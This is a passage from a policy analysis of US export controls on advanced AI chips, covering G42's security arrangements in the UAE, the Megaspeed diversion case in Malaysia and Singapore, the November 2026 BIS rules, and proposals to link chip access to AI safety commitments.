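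All of this describes G42 monitoring itself. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador in Washington also promised regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). When the November licences came through, G42 announced that the environment had been "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The best outside confirmation came after a meeting of officials in March 2026, when the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" environment, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). No auditor or audit result appears in any of these statements.

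G42's standard is also looser than BIS's validated end user guidelines, which call for yearly outside attestation. G42 says its controls are aligned with US standards "including NIST SP 800-53 principles", but a company can follow principles without passing a test. The unpublished licence terms may well be stricter than what the press release describes.

In February 2026 G42 announced another layer, the "common operating picture", which would show officials where the American chips are, who controls them and what they are authorised to do. G42 also wants to track the work on its clusters cryptographically, down to the token (a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes). This tamper-proof record could reveal a large block of computing that no approved customer had paid for. It would be less useful for catching an approved customer who passes the output to somebody else, because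 the tokens would look the same either way.

Accounts differ on how much of this system is running. G42 wrote of its "intent to develop" it. In the State Department's account of the March meeting, G42 and its US partners were "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls it a pilot, but then describes the tracking of every token in the present tense. The same page quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praising it as "a voluntary framework". If it is voluntary, G42 could presumably switch it off without violating a licence.

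Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee raise a different objection in *American National Security for Sale*. They argue that because G42 owns the framework, it can define standards that suit its future chip purchases. That is a fair worry about any company that designs its own inspection, but an independent assessor with published criteria would mostly resolve it.

### The missile allegation

In October 2025, while G42 was waiting for its licence, the Financial Times published a more serious charge. According to Middle East Eye's summary, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. US officials believed it would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American aircraft in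 a war over Taiwan.

The Financial Times reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the technology, and that the UAE may not have broken any laws. Its sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't easily check intelligence findings. The think tank FDD (2025) repeats the story without independent evidence. In January 2024, G42 denied having any connections to China's military industry, a denial broad enough to contradict the charge. Its claim to have turned towards the United States in 2022 is a weaker defence, because a transfer before then could be consistent with both the claim and the intelligence.

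The alleged transfer predates every promise in this section, so it can't show that G42 broke one. It does show a limit of the Regulated Technology Environment, which guards chips. If the story is true, Huawei received software and know-how, which a company can pass on from an ordinary office. The Commerce Department approved G42's chips 25 days after the story appeared.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a more favourable position in the country groups that determine which exports can go without a licence. The UAE left two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and joined A:5, a group of close partners. Ata (2026), in *US eases export controls on UAE*, notes that it was the first Arab state to do so.

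Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and BIS keeps a list of those who don't. UAE government agencies are on it, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. Eight American companies are on it with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on the list are G42 and Core42, G42's cloud business. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

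For G42 the change removed the document that had carried its security terms.

| Check on G42's chips | Licences of November 2025 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval by BIS | Yes, for up to 35,000 chips | No, and the rule sets no cap |
| Security and reporting terms | A condition of the licence | None in the rule, though contracts or the 2025 framework may supply some |
| Approved recipients only | Yes | Yes, and every end user must be on the list |
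| Ban on weapons uses and blacklisted users | Yes | Yes |
| Records of shipments | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry | Not public | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42, unless BIS extends it |

Most of the remaining checks fall to the exporter. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) tells sellers to keep doing full reviews of the parties, the end use and sanctions. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns them to confirm that a shipment needs no licence. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. None of these checks covers how a data centre guards its chips after they arrive. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork, which means fewer chances to set terms.

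BIS has since tightened its controls with a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as a control on end use, and approval under the July rule doesn't override such controls. G42 would therefore probably need permission to rent many of its chips to a Chinese customer.

### Did conduct earn the access?

Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, told Gulf News that the new status recognised the UAE's robust export controls and compliance. Xiao has said that G42 spent more than two years building a track record as a reliable partner.

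BIS gives its reasons in the rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It first cites decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It then cites trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS also cites compliance, calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and saying it is acting partly "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls".

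That passage is about a commitment by the UAE state, whose record is mixed. Biden officials had singled out the country for letting Russia get around sanctions, according to Middle East Eye. The rule offers no evidence about G42. BIS doesn't mention the Regulated Technology Environment, an audit, or how well the company had kept to its November terms. There was little to report on those terms, because the ambassador confirmed only in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. BIS could also have cited experience with the older, Biden-era chips, but it doesn't.

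The Wall Street Journal's account, as summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, also suggests that the UAE's help in the war, rather than G42's conduct, led to the decision. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the Iran campaign began, they went directly to the White House and cited India as a country that had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the newspaper that being a great partner on Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise links the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

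Senate Banking Democrats offer a less flattering explanation. They write that an entity tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined its board. The senators count ten later decisions that favoured the UAE, including the November licence. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The report comes from the president's political opponents, and its evidence for the order of events is stronger than its evidence that the investment caused the decisions. Some of the ten decisions, such as dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, also benefited more than a hundred other countries. But a company that could hope to win access to chips through such deals would have less reason to spend money on security.

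The two governments do measure investment. The UAE Embassy says the US Commerce Secretary reviewed a progress report showing the UAE well ahead of the first-year targets for its $1.4 trillion pledge. Neither government has published anything comparable about G42's security.

Saudi Arabia is the closest available comparison. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, launched in May 2025, so it had no record of giving up Chinese suppliers under American pressure. Yet it got approval on the same day as G42 for the same computing power, equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on the same kind of terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes both countries' deals as pairings of Gulf money with US technology. If two years of good conduct had been required to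 get chips, Humain would have had to wait. The US treated the two countries differently only from July 2026, when the UAE got its exemption and Saudi Arabia did not, and the first reasons BIS gave were military.

Breaking with Huawei was probably necessary for G42 to get chips, but far from sufficient. Neither administration would likely have licensed chips for a data centre full of Huawei equipment. After the break, the timing and size of each shipment seem to have depended on investment and the war. A company in G42's position would conclude from this that one visible concession brings large benefits and that steady good behaviour adds little.

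Under the terms for 2027, G42 and Core42 can keep their access without a new application if they become American companies by 6 April. People familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that G42 plans to do this, with mostly American investors as owners. If the companies don't become American, they must apply, and the Commerce Secretary will decide within 30 days in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Pentagon, where officials had doubted G42's break with China, has no formal role in the decision. For a related exemption on military and dual-use goods, BIS says it will weigh an applicant's compliance record, which would be the first formal review of conduct in this process. A change of ownership would let G42 avoid that review, although it would also put the company more firmly within reach of US courts.

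### AI safety practice

UAE developers have made some commitments on the dangers of AI models themselves. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research centre behind the Falcon models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish a framework for managing severe risks. G42 published its framework in February 2025, when it was due.

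The pledge explains the framework well enough without any chip bargain. The other signatories included several American companies that needed no licence and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that US rules barred from buying the best chips. Microsoft, which had signed its agreement with G42 a month before the summit, also signed the pledge and may have encouraged its new partner.

The Microsoft agreement itself is a more direct link, since it covers "responsible AI". In it, the two companies promised to meet or exceed US standards, but in 2024 the United States had hardly any binding standards for testing AI models, so the promise required very little. In February 2025 G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which funds research and promotes good practice in the Middle East and the Global South. Microsoft presents it as part of the trust that chip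 exports require. The foundation is the clearest example of AI safety work that grew out of the chip relationship, but it has no power to inspect a model or delay a release.

The published descriptions of the November 2025 licences cover only security and reporting, and the July 2026 rule does not require model testing. The monitoring G42 built to satisfy export officials could still help with safety, because it might detect a customer training a model large enough to be dangerous. At present, G42 would be the one to detect this, and no published term requires it to tell anyone.

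## Megaspeed and the inspections in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips without having to accept the kind of terms G42 did. Nvidia, US officials and Malaysia's trade ministry have all since inspected its operations or those of its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, but none has published a full count of the chips. The United States suspects Megaspeed of smuggling some of them to China, and in November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its trade blacklist. No court or agency has found that any chips were diverted.

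### How the chips reached Malaysia

Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023, when it changed its name as it moved into AI computing, according to a Reuters timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026). It had just split off from a Chinese gaming company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports, drawing on trade records, that Megaspeed then set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying China's military. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office identifies that company as Inspur.

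Bloomberg later reported a much higher total. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed at least $4.6 billion of imports by November 2025, or 136,000 chips, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Megaspeed rented out computing power on its chips, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba was the customer at many of its sites.

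Much of this was probably legal. A company based in Singapore could buy advanced chips for use in Malaysia without a US licence, unless its ultimate parent was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rules also mostly did not cover renting computing power to Chinese customers. BIS concluded in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

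Megaspeed had no licence to which security conditions could be attached. It had to obey the general prohibitions, such as the one on sending the chips to China, but it had not agreed to report its stock or customers to BIS. Inspectors therefore had no declaration from the company to check. Nvidia had sales records, but it sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it often knows about the final buyer only through them.

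### Who visited, and what they could see

Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres and saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg. If more than 68,000 had arrived, most were somewhere else. Some may have been at sites the staff did not visit, and others may still have been in storage. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, which is consistent with the count because staff could not tell from the chips they saw where the others were.

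Nvidia is also a poor judge in this case because it made money from the sales, which is a reason to want an independent count.

The US government's check came in June 2025. BIS had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed the chief executive. (An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is used as declared.)

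The statement does not give the address or result of the check. Since Singaporean police took part, it was presumably in Singapore, where Megaspeed had an office. The chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. A visit to the office could have produced contracts, invoices and the chief executive's account, which matter in a criminal case, but it could not have shown how many chips were in either country.

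US officials also found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, which relays press findings. This shows that those chips had reached Malaysia, but it is weak evidence of anything else, because servers would be boxed both in a data centre waiting for power or cooling and in a warehouse preparing to ship them on.

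Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry visited the data centres where Speedmatrix rents space. On 10 November 2026 the minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, since there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later the ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were part of routine monitoring of the sector (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). By then it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country.

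The ministry had little to compare its observations with. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, so the ministry had no list of approved chips for Speedmatrix, although customs had import declarations. Malaysian rules also do not require data centres to disclose who uses them, according to Teoh. An official could confirm that a tenant existed and had servers running, but would have had no legal basis for demanding customers' names.

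The governments also seem to have shared little information. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies. Malaysia's prime minister said neither country had made a formal request to his country. The evidence was spread across three countries, with the sales records in the United States, the company in Singapore and many of the machines in Malaysia.

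### How a visit can miss diversion

Chips can arrive the day before an inspection or leave the day after. A company with several sites can also show the same servers twice if the visits fall weeks apart and the inspectors do not record serial numbers. Simultaneous, unannounced visits would make this much harder, but a foreign agency can rarely arrive unannounced because it needs the host government's consent.

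Opening thousands of servers would take too long, so inspectors check a sample, and the result depends heavily on how they choose it. Suppose that Nvidia's records list 10,000 chips for a site and 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random from the records and asks to see each chip has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 serial numbers to raise it to 95%.

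An inspector who picks 50 chips from the racks and looks them up in the records will find all 50 listed, however many others are missing. This method tests only whether the chips on site are genuine. Tours naturally work this way because the host leads the visitor to the machines.

The gap Bloomberg reported was so large that even a small sample from the sales records would have turned up missing chips. Checking Megaspeed's explanation would be harder. If the company said the chips were in Indonesia, a Malaysian official would have no power to inspect them there, and a BIS agent would need to arrange another visit with the Indonesian government.

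Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on the host. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each Nvidia H100, including its share of the server and the network, and Blackwell chips need more. At that rate, 136,000 chips would draw at least 190 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and its imports helped raise suspicion. A shortfall in power would show that many chips were not running in Megaspeed's data centres, but not whether they were in a warehouse or in China.

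Counting chips cannot detect remote use by a barred customer, because every chip stays where it should be. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold by Fortune (2025). An inspector who arrived during their stay would have found the right number of chips, all in use. Location data from the chips would not have revealed anything wrong either. The evidence would have been in the rental contract, the access logs and the visitors' book.

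### What investigators allege

The claims about Megaspeed differ greatly in how well anyone has established them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Bloomberg, from customs records | Documented in trade data |
| Most of its Blackwell chips were not at the sites Nvidia visited | Bloomberg | Reported, with possible innocent explanations |
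| Some chips went on to China | US investigators suspect it | Criminal investigation, no reported charges |
| Chinese interests own part of Megaspeed | C4ADS, a US research group | Possible ties, not established |
| Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies | Bloomberg and the New York Times | Reported, and not necessarily illegal at the time |
| Seven companies pose a "significant risk" of diversion | A committee of US government departments | Official decision about risk, not a finding of diversion |

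Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as the missing chips. C4ADS (2026) describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is a company based in China, its purchases needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Inspecting a server room would not help establish who owns the company.

BIS added the seven companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for items covered by US export rules. It will refuse their applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The government does not have to prove a violation to list a company, and the notice does not identify any chips that reached China. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which CNBC, citing Reuters, described as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted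 chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports.

Singapore's best-known criminal case over server purchases is sometimes mentioned alongside Megaspeed. Prosecutors there have charged several people, and in November 2026 they charged another executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The same article reports that Megaspeed said it would audit its stock, but no public evidence so far shows that the 917 servers passed through Megaspeed. A link could still emerge, since Singapore's 2025 investigation covered several companies.

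Singapore's cases also show how quickly authorities can lose track of servers. When the authorities announced a fraud investigation into server shipments in early 2025, they knew the servers had gone to Malaysia. The minister in charge said they did not know whether the servers had stayed there, according to Fortune (2025).

Documented smuggling through the region is much smaller than Megaspeed's reported imports. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.3% of those imports. The true total is certainly higher. Epoch AI notes that US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. The accused worked for a US seller, so prosecutors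 can reach them far more easily than a buyer in Shanghai.

### What changed under pressure

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country, a rule the Associated Press attributes to US pressure.

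On 15 October 2026, customs officers intercepted 30 servers worth $12.2 million at Malaysia's main airport, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The exporter had declared them as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers. The October shipment was worth nearly as much as the combined value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS had traced over three years.

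These seizures are good evidence that officials enforce the permit requirement, but poor evidence that smuggling has fallen, because seizures rise both when officers search harder and when smugglers send more. The seized goods were also in transit at an airport, where they are easier to catch than chips that a company imports openly for its own data centre and later moves out.

The permit requirement came too late to cover much of what investigators are examining at Megaspeed. Most of the company's Blackwell chips had arrived by about the middle of 2025, and any that left Malaysia before July needed no Malaysian permit, although a false customs declaration would still have been an offence. The permit also covers only chips that leave the country, so Malaysian data centres could continue serving Chinese customers. People in the industry estimate that these customers account for about half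 of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Restricting chip exports cost Malaysia less than restricting that business would have, and the choice is roughly what one would expect of a government under pressure from one large trading partner and earning money from another.

Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. By November 2026 it required its cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is conditional access run by the seller, and it reaches buyers that no licence covers. But the condition is lenient, since a partner can still earn nearly half its revenue in China, and it depends on revenue figures that the partner supplies.

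The "no sell" listing may not have stopped deliveries at once. Bloomberg's customs data show another batch of Blackwell chips reaching Megaspeed around November 2025, about five months after the listing. The chips may have come from earlier orders or from a distributor's stock. A seller's ban takes longer to work when most sales go through other companies.

Two data centre owners dropped Megaspeed as a tenant. In April 2026, months before the blacklisting, Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, replaced it with another cloud provider at a Malaysian site, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). DayOne, a Singaporean operator that hopes to list its shares in the United States, began telling lenders on 24 November that it was ending Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease, according to a Bloomberg story retold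 in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

DayOne's choice of audience suggests that the pressure came through financing. Data centres depend on borrowed money, and a Malaysian banker told the Straits Times that once the United States opens an investigation, "no lender will touch you". Bankers also said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in the country had stalled. YTL Power, whose data centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. Within days, fear of losing credit affected companies that had broken no rule and faced no penalty.

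Dropping a suspect tenant is a real change in conduct, but it doesn't show where the tenant's chips are. On the rough power figure above, 18 megawatts could run about 13,000 H100s. If Speedmatrix has to leave, its servers will have to be moved, which would make it easier for some of them to disappear. The blacklisting also removed most of Washington's leverage over Megaspeed. The company can no longer expect to buy US chips, so it has less reason to keep careful records of those it owns, though it still risks prosecution.

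The timing would not do much to deter violators either. BIS opened its investigation in 2024, checked the company in June 2025 and blacklisted it 17 months later. By then the case had become front-page news. The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that export penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the previous administration. Those figures cover punishment in cases already made, so they don't measure how likely a violator is to be caught.

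### The licence rules of November 2026

The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 addresses both gaps in the Megaspeed case and also repeals the Diffusion Rule. The first part is a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

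A company like Megaspeed would now have to apply before buying chips for Malaysia. BIS could ask about its owners, sites and customers, and inspectors could then check the answers. But the extra applications and checks will need staff, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity among the doubts about the rule.

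The first effect was that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report described in Morales (2026), *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Careful data centres in Johor lost their deliveries along with careless ones. The exemption also depends on nationality, so a foreign operator can escape the licence requirement by becoming a subsidiary of an American company but not by improving its security.

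Malaysia may draw a similar conclusion. It introduced the permit Washington wanted and seized more than 100 servers, but ended up on the list anyway. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may answer with import restrictions, a lower export status or more blacklisting. Its summary explains how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but does not mention what a country would have to do to get off it. A government that sees only penalties has a reason to avoid scandal, but not necessarily to look for smugglers.

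The second part of the rule deals with remote use. It requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the parties know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

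12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 760 chips would fill about 95 servers of the usual eight-chip kind, and are roughly one seventeenth of what Speedmatrix's lease at DayOne could power. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips, so 760 is far too few for that, but it is enough to run finished models for many users or to adapt a smaller one. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, does not need a licence.

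The limit covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator could supply Chinese customers with 7,500 chips' worth of computing power without a licence by putting 750 chips in each of ten buildings that aren't networked together. This would suit a customer with many small jobs but do little for one training a single large model, because the buildings would have to exchange data constantly and would then count as linked.

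The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit two years after buying its chips, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. This prevents the simplest form of paper compliance, in which a buyer declares a harmless use and changes it once the chips are installed. Data centres must also check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Neither part of the rule, as BIS summarises it, deals with AI safety practice.

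Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide the applications case by case. An operator that doesn't apply may have cut its Chinese business, split it between buildings or carried on as before. BIS would need customer lists to tell which, and Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose them.

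## Proposals to exchange chips for AI safety commitments

Since 2023, researchers have proposed asking chip recipients for more than guards and customer lists. The most ambitious plans would require a country to regulate its AI developers before it could import advanced chips. No government has published a signed agreement that makes chip supply depend on testing AI models, publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents.

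### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. To be certified, a country would have to license the development and deployment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for example by requiring a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator what data, hardware and procedures it planned to use. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the model's dangers, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.

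The organisation would check whether a country had such a law and could enforce it. Trager and colleagues compare these checks with those of the Financial Action Task Force, which uses 11 outcomes to assess how well countries fight money laundering.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on an uncertified country's AI, and they could also stop exporting chips to it. A certificate wouldn't guarantee access to chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

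The organisation could also require every member to write these trade bans into its own law. A government that punishes a rule-breaker normally bears the cost itself, so each prefers to leave punishment to others. With the bans already in law, members would have to act together to spare a violator. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could still collapse if a few large markets left.

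Much of this design comes from aviation, where an international body sets standards and individual countries act on them. The United States can bar airlines based in countries whose regulators don't meet those standards. National regulators would deal with the AI companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the companies' secrets.

A 2022 analysis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited as evidence that trade penalties work, found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. Many of those treaties are about trade itself, so the finding is weaker support for attaching trade penalties to AI safety.

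Few countries are ready for certification today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms. But only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical cutoff to decide which models their rules cover, as a training threshold would require. Those two would probably qualify first without changing much, which is another example of the selection effect.

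### Plans modelled on nuclear trade

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a group of countries make shared commitments on AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, and would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members. They would also try to keep non-members from getting dangerous AI, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing and controlling nuclear technology.

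A central organisation would publish standards. Its experts and member countries would check compliance, and powerful members would contribute findings from their intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software.

The shared benefits, such as cash or subsidised access to models and computing power, would compensate members for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe warns that a member could collect chips and model weights and then leave. Rented computing power would be safer, since the provider can switch it off.

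*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models its proposal more closely on the nuclear arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with safeguards set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with the agency's safeguards. Countries that later complied could then buy the chips.

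Belfield thinks the agreement would need only a few active members because many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. By comparison, each item that the main nuclear export group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

AI safety comes last in his plan, though. Members would first give advanced chips identity numbers and register them, then audit who holds them, then add security features to the chips themselves. They would use chip access to reinforce the agency's safeguards only in the fourth phase, and governments that cared mainly about smuggling could stop before then. The nuclear precedent suggests progress could also be slow. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement, and at that pace an AI agency founded in 2027 would have one in 2040.

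The threat of a cutoff is also weaker for chips than for uranium. O'Keefe points out that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Cutting off a country's chips would therefore hurt its hospitals, banks and universities as well as its AI developers, and a supplier might hesitate to do that over a missed safety test.

### Rewarding safer chips

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would put the burden on chipmakers. A US licence exception let a company in much of the world receive up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year, or the equivalent. Burga would cut that to 200 in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but keep the limit of 1,700 for chips with security features that BIS had certified. At the prices he uses, that is the difference between $5 million and $42.5 million in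 sales to each customer.

The chipmaker would have to prove that the features work. These features might reveal a chip's approximate location, or slow the chip down if its owner tries to train a powerful model that the rules forbid. Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features.

Because the safeguard is built into the chip, a buyer couldn't satisfy this condition with paperwork, but it also wouldn't have to change its conduct. The features might prevent a forbidden training run, but they wouldn't show whether a developer had tested a permitted model for dangers.

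Burga's precedent is encryption rather than nuclear trade or aviation. Since 2016, US rules have exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypt it to a set standard, and all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet it. That is good evidence that an export condition can spread a practice. But those firms were American, and they could build the feature once and sell it to many customers, whereas an AI developer has to pay for safety testing with each new model.

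Burga wanted to amend a licence exception that came from the Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has since repealed. His proposal would probably need a different rule to build on.

### What governments have asked for

The closest signed arrangement to such an exchange is Microsoft's agreement with G42, which covers responsible AI. The US and UAE governments oversaw it, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). The published descriptions don't specify any test, safety framework or incident report, and there is no public evidence that any chip licence depended on the responsible AI terms.

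Washington's main diplomatic effort on AI supply is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries. In June 2026, 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The declaration concerns regulatory policy (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*), but critics have faulted the initiative as a whole for being non-binding, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

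Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, agreeing to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and to set up five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chain security (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). None of the groups deals with model testing, and the declaration creates no treaty obligations. The signatories include the UAE, Qatar and Singapore (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026), so the United States was dealing with several chip buyers and asked them for security commitments.

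The United States has also discussed AI risks directly with China. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by September 2026 the talks on guardrails had led to no signed agreement, and the chips Washington had licensed for China were not shipping. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how. Neither report describes an offer of chips in return for safety commitments.

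| Proposal or practice | Requirement concerning AI models | Who checks | What a country or company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
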